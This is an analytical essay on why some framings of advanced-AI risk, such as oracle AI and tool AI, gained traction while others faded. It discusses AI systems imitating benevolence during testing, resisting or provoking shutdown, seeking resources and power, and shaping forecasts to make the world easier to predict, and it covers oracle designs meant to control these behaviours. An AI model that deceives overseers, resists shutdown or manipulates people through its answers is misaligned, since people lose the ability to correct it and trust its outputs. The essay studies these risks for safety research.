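# Why some alternative framings of advanced AI risk gained traction while others faded

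## What was the standard picture of AI risk, and what were the alternatives?

Since the early 2000s, a growing number of researchers, funders and forum writers have worked on the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Members of this safety community disagree about how likely that is, what kind of thing advanced AI will be, and where its danger lies. A framing is a basic picture that answers the last two questions. For most of the community's history, the dominant framing was a single, very capable machine pursuing the wrong goal. Other writers proposed AI that only answers questions, AI that people use as a tool, AI as a large set of separate services, and slow failure across many systems at once. Some of these alternatives gained much more support than others, and the quality of the arguments is only one possible reason.

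### The agent picture

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. In the agent picture, the main danger is one highly capable agent whose goal is wrong. The idea behind it goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, turned this into an argument about goals. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, note that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both relied on decision theory, at a time when AI researchers in general had come to model their systems as rational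 agents that maximise expected value.

In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) described a powerful AI as an "optimization process", a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. When a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, he cannot predict the turns, but he can predict where the car will end up. Similarly, an observer who knew a powerful AI's target might foresee the outcome without foreseeing any of the moves. Yudkowsky also warned against inferring what a machine would do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that does not mean it would. By the same reasoning, capability alone does not show that an AI will kill everyone, or that it will cure cancer.

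So the argument needed claims about goals, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied two. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Someone who believes that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them can therefore still accept the thesis, since a machine might plan superbly and lack that kind of rationality. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent whichever goal one likes.

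The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Building on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists then, whether or not it values its own survival. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32.

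In the standard picture, an AI could be dangerous without being hostile. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and argued that the danger was competition for resources, because people need energy and matter to live and an AI may have other uses for both. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop, which would make good behaviour in testing poor evidence of safety. An off switch is not an easy remedy either. In work that Burden and colleagues summarise, Nate Soares and co-authors looked at how much value an agent should place on people pressing the switch. If the value is too low, the agent resists, and if it is too high, the agent provokes people into pressing it.

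Later readers often passed over a qualification in Bostrom's paper. His strongest conclusions about unlimited resource acquisition concern a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. Bostrom wrote that for agents facing others of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways nobody yet fully understood. The picture of one machine taking everything therefore also depends on the claim that one machine could get far enough ahead of the others.

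That claim was the sudden jump. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that there were two opposing pressures, since each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one while the easy improvements run out. They expected the first to win. If software was the bottleneck, then plenty of cheap hardware would be waiting when the software arrived, and humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilisation, were probably nowhere near the ceiling. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the same contest into a formula:

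rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of the effort. If effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays flat, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. The leading project might then gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a hostile review that reconstructs the book's argument premise by premise, lists this as the argument's second premise, after the claim that someone is likely to build superintelligence.

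People disputed the jump from the beginning. The economist Robin Hanson argued against it in a 2008 exchange that MIRI later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Brundage (2015), *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review of Bostrom's book, collected three further doubts. Hanson held that "intelligence" names many separate good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds its progress, which fits poorly with a formula that has effort in the numerator. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might block further progress. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown that a rapid explosion was worth serious study but had not settled whether it would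 happen. That seems right, because the evidence on both sides consisted largely of analogies. In *New report*, the 2013 announcement of a long paper on the subject, Yudkowsky offered the growth of hominid brains over evolutionary time as an example.

A different objection concerns the machine's goals. Ben Garfinkel, whose critique Burden and colleagues report, pointed out that most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but passengers need not worry because engineers do not pick arrangements at random. Similarly, a property shared by most possible goals need not belong to the goals that developers actually produce. The two theses show that a very intelligent machine could cause a bad outcome. They do not establish how likely that is, which depends on how developers train the machine and whether they notice and correct early failures.

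The standard picture was short enough to spread easily. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) reduced it to a list. Yudkowsky later put a similar list to the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which items he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed with the first item's claim that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of that item too full of jargon to judge. The core of the picture has also lasted. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

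### The alternatives

An oracle AI affects the world only by answering questions. Bostrom named it, and in 2012 he, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published the main study of it. They cautiously concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI free to act.

Tool AI works out options and displays them but leaves the action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute. His example was Google Maps, which finds a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car.

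Eric Drexler proposed the AI services model, or Comprehensive AI Services, in 2019. He expected general capability to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, which people could combine to reach superhuman performance across a wide range of work.

Some alternative accounts still end in catastrophe, but they attribute it to gradual change or the failure of many AI systems rather than to a single machine. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a world in which humanity hands more and more work to AI systems trained on slightly wrong measures of success, until people have lost most of their influence. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors described a related process, which they called gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state.

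*Superintelligence* sorted possible systems into four "castes". An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of long-range aims, and a tool is not designed to pursue goals. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, her guide to the chapter on castes, suggested that they differ on two scales: how goal-directed the system is, and how much continuing say people have in what it does. Bostrom thought each caste could more or less emulate the others, so the choice among them affected control but did not limit what the machine could ultimately do. Both the castes and Grace's scales sort single machines, so neither has an obvious place for Drexler's services or Christiano's slow failure.

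### Forecasts, designs and threat models

Much of the confusion in these debates comes from treating framings as answers to the same question. A framing can be a forecast of what AI will be like, a proposal for how to design it, or a threat model of how it fails. The research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, describes threat models as rigorous explorations of a potential risk, meant to clarify how large it is and what it would look like, and gives Bostrom's book as an example. Oracle AI and tool AI are both design proposals, though Karnofsky supported tool AI with an observation about existing software that sounded much like a forecast. Burden and colleagues call Drexler's model "both descriptive and prescriptive". Drexler expects services to come before general agents, and argues that people should build services because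 they are safer.

A proposed design has to meet a higher standard than a threat model, because it has to work and developers have to choose it. Grace pointed out in 2014 that a machine that waits for human approval needs a human there to approve, which requires labour and may cause long delays. Even if these disadvantages are tiny compared with a catastrophe, they may stop the supervised machine from competing with an autonomous one, and one developer who prefers the autonomous version can be enough to bring the danger back. A threat model only has to describe one plausible way for things to go wrong. If the stakes are extinction, people have a reason to study it even at fairly low odds. A threat model can also incorporate an objection that would defeat a design, as Christiano's story does with the objection to tool AI that competition will push everyone towards the dangerous version.

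This asymmetry alone is reason to expect threat models to outlast designs, regardless of who argued better. But once several plausible threat models compete for the same researchers and money, plausibility is not enough, and defenders of each have to show that theirs is more likely or more neglected.

### What counts as success

Uptake, meaning how far a framing caught on, breaks down into four things that people can at least roughly observe.

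- Attention: votes, citations, places on reading lists.
- Agreement: surveys and recorded changes of mind.
- Resources: grants, jobs, research teams.
- Use: a role in working systems, safety tests or law.

Attention is the kind of traction that is easiest to count, but also the easiest to misread. The *Oracle AI* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the community's debate takes place, lists posts on the subject with their votes. "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a 2019 story about a prediction machine that goes wrong, has 364 votes. A post from the same year defending research on oracles has 22. Readers were plainly interested in oracles, but mostly in a cautionary tale about them.

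The reception of *Superintelligence* shows that a framing can attract attention and money without winning as much agreement or being ready to use. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, a large sum for the field at the time. Brundage reports that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. But Hanson, Grace and Bengio had doubts, and a later survey that Burden and colleagues cite found leading safety and governance researchers still considerably divided over which scenarios were most likely. Brundage judged that none of the book's better solutions was detailed enough for anyone to implement soon.

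### Four explanations

One framing might do better than another because its defenders have the clearer argument. If so, uptake should shift after someone publishes a strong case or a strong reply, and people who change their minds should be able to name what changed them. Alternatively, framings may rise and fall with the AI of the day. In that case, shifts in uptake should follow new systems rather than new papers, and the same argument that readers ignored one year might persuade them a few years later.

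If institutional backing explains which framings spread, a framing should prosper where an organisation pays people to develop it, and stall when a lone author moves on, whatever its merits. The last candidate explanation is compatibility with what the community already believed. If that matters most, new framings that keep the old premises about misaligned goals and power-seeking, and change only the scenario, should spread easily. New framings that imply existing research addresses the wrong problem should meet resistance, or be restated in the old vocabulary.

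The explanations for why a framing gained traction are hard to separate. Good arguments attract funders, funded researchers have time to improve their arguments, and readers find an argument clearer when it fits their beliefs. There are too few framings to settle the question statistically. The informative cases are those where the explanations imply different outcomes, such as a well-supported framing that failed to gain traction.

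### Hindsight, and who wrote the history

How well an old argument about AI seems to have held up depends on when it is judged. In 2023 Burden and colleagues described foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) as generally of little help with practical work and as having no intentions of their own. By September 2025 AI Frontiers could cite systems that drafted legal briefs and solved advanced mathematics problems. A judgment of tool AI would probably have been more favorable in 2023 than in September 2025. Whether events supported Karnofsky's argument is also a separate question from whether he argued well on the evidence available in 2012.

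The written record also leans towards the agent picture, because its supporters wrote much of it. The LessWrong entry on tool AI presents Karnofsky's proposal and ends with Yudkowsky's objections. The forum's *Oracle AI* page repeats a taxonomy in which true AIs are goal-oriented agents, so a machine that answers questions and has no goals is "by definition not an AI at all". But the dispute was about whether such a machine could be highly intelligent. Burden and colleagues are much fairer and welcome the criticism of the early arguments, but even they introduce Drexler's model as a challenge to one premise of the case for extinction risk, and then ask how much it weakens that case.

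## Why did oracle AI remain a specialist proposal?

Newcomers to AI safety keep reinventing oracle AI. They reason that if a superintelligent machine is dangerous because of what it might do, we could build one that only answers questions. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) sets out both sides of a conversation he had evidently had many times. The newcomer usually begins by saying that such a machine would need no goals, since it would just answer.

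Yudkowsky replied that an oracle would need goals to think. Good answers to hard questions are a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so to find one the machine has to choose what information to gather, which methods to try and, if it improves itself, how to change its own code. He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless to them, as when someone looks at a watch and says "7:30" without noticing that they want anything. A machine that pursues correct answers powerfully enough has the usual instrumental reasons to acquire resources. In the extreme case described in LessWrong's entry on oracles, the machine turns everything around it into computer hardware to answer a little more reliably.

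He accepted that an oracle might be possible, but argued that getting a machine to answer questions as its programmers intended, and otherwise leave the world alone, was already a large part of the problem of giving an AI good values. If he was right, building an oracle instead would save very little work. This objection was more damaging than the objection that oracles were dangerous, because every proposed design was dangerous. Still, he wrote in the comments that he re-examined the idea every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important.

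Bostrom himself assessed the idea in a 2012 study with Armstrong and Sandberg. They found weaknesses in the ways of containing an oracle that they examined. They also discussed how to check an oracle's accuracy, and how the people questioning it might be the weak point. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Although all three were sympathetic to the idea, their study gave readers no reason to drop other work and build oracles.

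### How an accurate answer can do harm

Even a machine that does nothing but answer affects the world through its answers. Suppose a bank has a 0.1 chance of failing this year if nobody makes a forecast. A trusted oracle then publishes a forecast p, nervous customers withdraw their money, and the chance becomes:

chance of failure = 0.1 + 0.8p

If the oracle publishes 0.1, the chance of failure rises to 0.18, so the forecast is too low. Publishing 0.18 raises it to 0.244. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, the fixed point at which p = 0.1 + 0.8p. But publishing that forecast makes the bank five times as likely to fail as publishing nothing would.

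In this example, each extra point of forecast adds 0.8 of a point of risk. Because that is less than one, only one forecast can be accurate. If customers react more steeply over some range, several forecasts can be. Suppose customers ignore any forecast below 0.3, leaving the chance of failure at 0.1, and all panic at any forecast above 0.7, raising it to 0.9. In between, the chance rises by two points for each point of forecast. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would then all be accurate. Publishing 0.1 would probably leave the bank standing and publishing 0.9 would probably destroy it, but nobody checking the record could fault either forecast.

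When more than one forecast would come true if the oracle made it, somebody or something has to choose between them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes, 2023) gives the example of a stock market that rises or falls as the oracle predicts. People would like the oracle to pick the forecast that is better for humanity, but then it needs human values, and oracles were supposed to avoid the problem of giving an AI those values.

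Rewarding accuracy does not help. If a forecaster has no influence on events, a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to an honest forecast. One common rule sets the penalty at the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. For the bank with the steep response, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected penalty of 0.09, although the bank would probably survive after the first and fail after the second. If the panic were slightly worse and pushed the chance of failure to 0.95, a forecast of 0.95 would have an expected penalty of less than 0.05, so an oracle that maximised its score would choose that forecast and would probably bring the bank down.

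The problem is worse for the first bank, where the only accurate forecast, 0.5, scores worst of all. Publishing it carries an expected penalty of 0.25. Publishing 0 makes the chance of failure 0.1, and publishing 1 makes it 0.9, so both forecasts are wrong, but each carries an expected penalty of only 0.1, the lowest available. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this can happen under any strictly proper scoring rule, though it also constructs rules for yes-or-no questions that make the error as small as one likes.

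The damage is limited in the case of a bank. Rubi and Johannes worry about a much more capable oracle with the same incentive to make the world predictable, because a world where everyone is dead may be very easy to predict.

### Armstrong's two designs

Armstrong spent much of the 2010s looking for oracle designs without this incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) presented two in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed the machine was arbitrarily intelligent, reasoning that a solution to the hardest case would also cover the easier ones.

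The first is the counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, an "erasure" happens: nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward rule is:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value of what it was asked about, and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader. Its best policy is to report what it would expect if nobody read the answer.

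For the bank, that is 0.1. Most of the time people read the 0.1, some withdraw money, and the true chance becomes 0.18. The oracle's answer is correct for a world in which it kept silent, but a little wrong for the actual one. For some purposes this is what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which builds a variant of the design, points out that a good warning about a future risk should lead people to act so that the prediction turns out false.

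Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a very small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company on course for a profit of 6, with a prediction of 6, would make 7.8. The network learned only from the erased cases. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the cases that people read. The experiment confirms that the rule works as the algebra implies, but it could not show what a highly capable system would do under the same rule, because the network could not model its readers.

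The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list that people have vetted in advance, which can be as short as "yes" and "no". If the question is which of 11 stocks will do best next week, the oracle might earn 1 for naming the best performer, 0.8 for the third best, and 0 for the worst. People read these answers, so naming a stock may still push its price up, and an oracle choosing among 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the bank with the steep response could still pick 0.9. The short list limits the harm an answer can do, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it. They also require each oracle to maximize reward only on its current question, so that it gains nothing by setting up a later one.

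Both designs make an oracle much less useful. Users lose the long conversation in which they might clarify what they meant. A low-bandwidth oracle asked to choose a drug cannot name one that isn't on the list it was given. A counterfactual oracle can handle only questions whose outcome an automatic system can score, and people have to produce that outcome even when they have not seen the oracle's answer. To find out whether a treatment works, for example, they must commit to testing it in the cases where the answer is erased. The oracle also learns only from those rare cases, which makes training slow and expensive.

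Operators also need unusual discipline, because after an erasure they must go without the answer, however badly they want it. Rubi and Johannes expect that in practice operators would rephrase the question and ask again, which would spoil the training signal. They also show that the protection can fail when there are several oracles. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle on the bank, and customers react to whichever forecast they can read. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but includes the effect of the other's. If the first predicts that the second will publish 0.1, it reports 0.18. If the second predicts that the first will publish 0.18, it reports 0.244. Their forecasts are consistent with each other only at 0.5, the self-fulfilling number that Armstrong's rule excludes for a single oracle.

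### The contest, the defence and the parable

In the summer of 2019 Armstrong tried to find out how useful oracles this restricted could be. His *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 on LessWrong for good questions to ask them, with $350 for each oracle design and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. His own example was choosing which AI safety project to fund. People could ask a low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, fund that team and another picked at random, and reward the oracle after a year if its team had done better.

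*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) came out almost a year later. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize and shared the low-bandwidth prize with a user called William_S. For the low-bandwidth oracle, Wei Dai proposed predicting crime, and William_S proposed having it criticise plans. The best counterfactual entries had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. One entry asked it to predict the most popular posts on a research forum over a future period, so that researchers could read them early.

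The entries also showed how little separates an oracle from an agent. One, titled "Superintelligent Agents", proposed asking the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. Armstrong paid $150 to cousin_it, a forum user who had suggested having the oracle predict a useful message that people would write a week later. But cousin_it realised that if a dangerous AI had taken control by then, it could write the message itself, and the oracle would deliver it to the present. Several oracles with overlapping forecasts could pass such messages back over much longer periods. At first cousin_it concluded that nobody should use oracles capable of long answers, but later accepted that pausing their use after each erasure would prevent the longer chains.

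Commenters raised a more basic objection. Even if the reward rule makes one behaviour earn the most, training may not produce a system that behaves that way for that reason. Evan Hubinger, who won $50, made this point about his own entry, and another participant called arguing from incentives "a doomed game".

A week after the contest opened, *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (Byrnes, 2019) argued against the other big doubt, that research on oracles was pointless because someone would always prefer a more useful agent. Byrnes granted that nobody knew how to build a safe oracle. He treated oracles and tools as nearly the same thing, although Karnofsky had insisted that a tool is not an oracle.

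Byrnes had five replies. People could use a weak oracle's advice to build a stronger one or to design a safe agent. They would have to agree to stop short of the most dangerous systems at some point anyway, and oracles might be a good place to stop because they could already supply most of the benefits. A rogue employee would probably find it harder to turn an oracle into a free-roaming agent than to remove the restraints from a cautious agent. A rule that general AI may only put pixels on a screen would be simpler to check than a rule about how cautious an agent must be. And perhaps oracles only had to suffice until people had better ideas, an argument he said he hated but could not entirely dismiss.

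The second reply seems the strongest, because it applies to every safety measure that reduces performance. The commenters mostly attacked the screen rule. One noted that leaving a human technically in the loop may change little, and that in areas such as high-frequency trading the whole advantage comes from removing the human. A company facing such a rule would also argue that its latest upgrade was still narrow AI. Byrnes conceded that his comparison would not matter if neither kind of agreement was possible. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking. He has also lost his enthusiasm for the route to safe oracles he proposed in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), which he posted on the same day as the original post.

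The piece that people remember is Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", published in October 2019, in which a machine's forecasts start to shape the events they predict. Two days later, John Maxwell (2019) offered a prize in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* for a good reason to think that this would happen by default. He argued that an ordinary predictor would treat itself like any other object in the world, and so would have no special incentive to make its own forecasts come true.

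Hubinger disagreed, arguing that training favours simple models and that it is simpler for a system to use the same machinery for making predictions and for representing itself. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, raised the issue of training data, which I think the rest of the dispute depends on. Training will tend to select for self-fulfilling answers if a system's predictions affect the data that its trainers later score it on, but probably not if the trainers use only data that the system cannot affect and then freeze it.

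Demski's own, subtler reply was to imagine someone who often asks the machine what he will do next and tends to follow the answer. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and he becomes more regular still. The result is a self-fulfilling forecast, even though nobody designed the machine to look for one.

LessWrong's list of posts on oracles gives a rough measure of how readers received all this.

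| Post | Date | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's contest | July 2019 | 59 | 154 |
| Byrnes's defence | August 2019 | 22 | 11 |
| Demski's parable | October 2019 | 364 | 43 |
| Contest results | June 2020 | 60 | 2 |

The first three appeared on one forum within three months, so growth in its readership cannot explain the gap in their scores. But a score mixes approval of an idea with enjoyment of the writing, which gives a short story an advantage over a contest notice or a post that its author labelled "low confidence". Scores also change over time. The parable had 354 points in an earlier copy of LessWrong's list. The contest is far ahead when ranked by comments, but entrants had to post their entries as comments and could win money. So oracle research could hold the attention of a small group willing to work on it, but we cannot tell from these numbers how many readers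 thought it was worth doing.

### Why the work stayed small

The suspicion that safe oracles were no easier to build than safe agents held oracle AI back. Oracles did have unsolved technical problems, but these do not by themselves explain the proposal's marginal position, because nobody in 2019 knew how to make an agent safe either, and the agent picture was not marginalized. Armstrong had argued that oracles were easier in a 2011 LessWrong post, which scored 5 points. Eight years later, a commenter told Byrnes that building an oracle that was not secretly an agent seemed as hard as all the other problems. Byrnes thought there might be easier routes to a safe oracle but had little confidence in them. Since nobody had shown that oracles were easier to make safe, researchers who accepted the agent picture had little reason to switch.

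People have doubted for just as long whether anyone would restrict a useful system to answering questions. Under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, one commenter predicted that the owner of an advice-only machine would be overrun by robots built by someone less cautious. This doubt probably put off people who cared mainly about strategy. I give it less weight, though, because it counts against nearly every restriction on AI, including those the community went on studying, and because in 2019 nobody yet had a machine that made the choice urgent.

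A bigger reason was the lack of anything to test. Maxwell and Hubinger disagreed about what training would produce, and neither could run the experiment. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed a substitute, in which a chess player would get advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether it was designed to help the player win or lose. The test would measure how likely the program had to be friendly before players did better by considering its advice than by ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for oracles than one of 20%. Miller and colleagues hoped that someone else would build the programs. They also called the oracle approach "only moderately promising" and expected it to work for a short time at best, even though Armstrong was a coauthor.

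Work on oracle AI depended heavily on Armstrong's interest, which was a weakness. He co-wrote the 2012 study, devised both designs, ran the contest and wrote about twenty of the posts on LessWrong's list.

Meanwhile, Armstrong's designs were beginning to look more like ordinary machine learning. In May 2019 his post *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* answered a question from Christiano by showing that a plain sequence predictor could do the work of a counterfactual oracle without a reward function. That September, Wei Dai argued in a post title that counterfactual oracles amount to online supervised learning (training that continues as new examples arrive) with randomly chosen training episodes. If so, the questions about oracles were questions about trained predictors in general, and researchers would soon have powerful ones to study. "Simulators", a 2022 essay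 on language models as predictors, has 684 points on the same LessWrong list, nearly twice the parable's score. That suggests the subject had drawn less interest earlier more for lack of a working example than for lack of a better argument.

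## Why did tool AI fail to displace the agent picture?

Tool AI started with advantages that oracle AI never had. It already had many working examples, such as search engines and route planners. Its main proponent, Karnofsky, also helped to run GiveWell, which influenced where donors gave, so the people he criticised had good reason to answer him, and they did so at length. By 2016 Karnofsky had largely given up the idea, though mostly for reasons that had little to do with their answers.

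### Google Maps as a picture of general AI

In May 2011 Karnofsky had a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and supported the Singularity Institute. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was also on the call, and suspected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might be the wrong concepts for whatever people actually built. Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email for six weeks and published the result (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). In it, Karnofsky described a "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and sketched it in a few lines of code.

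The program interprets the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, and scores each outcome against the request. It then reports the highest-scoring action through an interface that lets the user explore what would happen at each stage. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He imagined that researchers would one day understand how people turn data into predictions, and would run the same method on better hardware.

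Tallinn replied that the prediction step was what worried him. Anything able to predict the effects of any action would already be a general intelligence, he argued, so calling that step a function hid the problems. He added that someone could easily turn the program into an agent. A short "master" program could keep asking it which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send them. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy and that his machine would be enormously dangerous, but he was thinking of what a greedy or malicious owner might do with it. Such an owner would have no use for research on giving AI good values.

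Tallinn tried to quantify the disagreement. He understood Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure that, barring some other disaster, the first general AI would be a tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for the moment. Tallinn gave the same combination less than a 10% chance because it contained too many "ands", and probably less than 1% after weighing the other evidence.

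A year later, on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) took the argument to LessWrong in a long post called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute, and tool AI supplied one of his three main objections. He now described the distinction as a difference between two short sets of instructions:

- Tool: calculate which action would maximise a quantity P, given a set of data D. Then display that action, its likely consequences and the main alternatives.
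- Agent: calculate which action would maximise P, given D. Then carry it out.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets a driver who dislikes it change the settings and see another. He thought such a program had no reason to trick anyone. It calculates what would maximise some quantity, but its instructions don't tell it to maximise that quantity, so he considered it a category error to say that it "wants" anything. For the same reason, he insisted that a tool is not an oracle. The oracles he had read about were agents, and people hoped either to confine them or to make them want to answer helpfully.

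Karnofsky made a forecast and a claim about safety, and either could be true without the other. He thought people should by default expect general AI to be a tool, because practically all software so far could run as one and usually did. He also claimed that tools would be far less dangerous than agents, even agents built on the best available theory of how to give a machine good goals. If the institute designed and switched on an all-powerful agent, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. A tool would let people experiment, and might even help them design a safe agent.

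Karnofsky also complained, fairly, that the institute had published almost nothing on the distinction. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and said he thought Karnofsky was wrong about tools, but that the institute had not answered the point clearly in writing.

Karnofsky anticipated three objections. The first was that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. The second was that gathering data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend that people collect more. The third was that competition would drive someone to build an agent. He answered that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would not bother to use the institute's safety theory, and that the world would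 then need security measures against reckless programmers. This may be a good argument against funding the institute, but in making it he concedes much of his forecast, because tools will not be the default if competition pushes people towards agents, however safe tools are.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied within a few months. His reply was mostly about safety and the institute's conduct, with only a paragraph or so on the forecast.

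He began by arguing that a planning tool would need much the same safety work as an agent. Both need an accurate model of the world, and both have to find their user in that model before they can serve the user's wishes. He compared thinking that the institute's skills applied only to agents to thinking that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. He granted that a tool that never modified itself would remove one part of the work. His argument answers the suggestion that the institute's research would be wasted if tools were the best approach. It only weakens the claim that tools are safer, because two machines can require the same expertise and still differ in how much damage a mistake would do.

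Yudkowsky next challenged the claim that a tool AI would be safe. He wrote that "Just show the user a plan" hides several unsolved problems that emerge when anyone tries to write it as mathematics, though it sounds simple in English. Karnofsky's program checked every possible action, but even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. Yudkowsky compared the task to solving a Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid humanity at problems like this would have to go far beyond looking up a route, doing original research and writing new programs.

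A tool AI would have to explain its plans to the people using it. The full explanation for a single pawn move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could require plans that people understand, but they would have to define understanding, and a program that pursued the wrong definition could do harm just by choosing what to tell people.

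Armstrong, who preferred oracles, made a similar objection in *Tools versus agents* (2012). Armstrong argued that a dangerous plan would be a long list of instructions, such as funding one laboratory and emailing a certain politician, with no "kill all humans" heading. People would rely on the tool's summary to understand the plan, so nearly the whole problem would become deciding what makes a good summary. They could not use a tool to compare summaries either, because they would not know what the summaries described. Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

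Whether this objection works depends on what the program is choosing. In Karnofsky's scheme it chooses an action a and then displays it:

choose a to maximise P, given D and given that people carry out a

Armstrong was worried about a program that chooses a message m for its effect on the reader:

choose m to maximise P, given D and given that people read m

A program that chooses messages by their effects may well select a misleading one because it scores best. That incentive is absent if the program just chooses an action and prints it, and one of Armstrong's commenters defended tools on roughly these grounds. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a thread that reposted Karnofsky's argument for separate discussion, a reader pointed out that his code did not settle which kind of program he meant.

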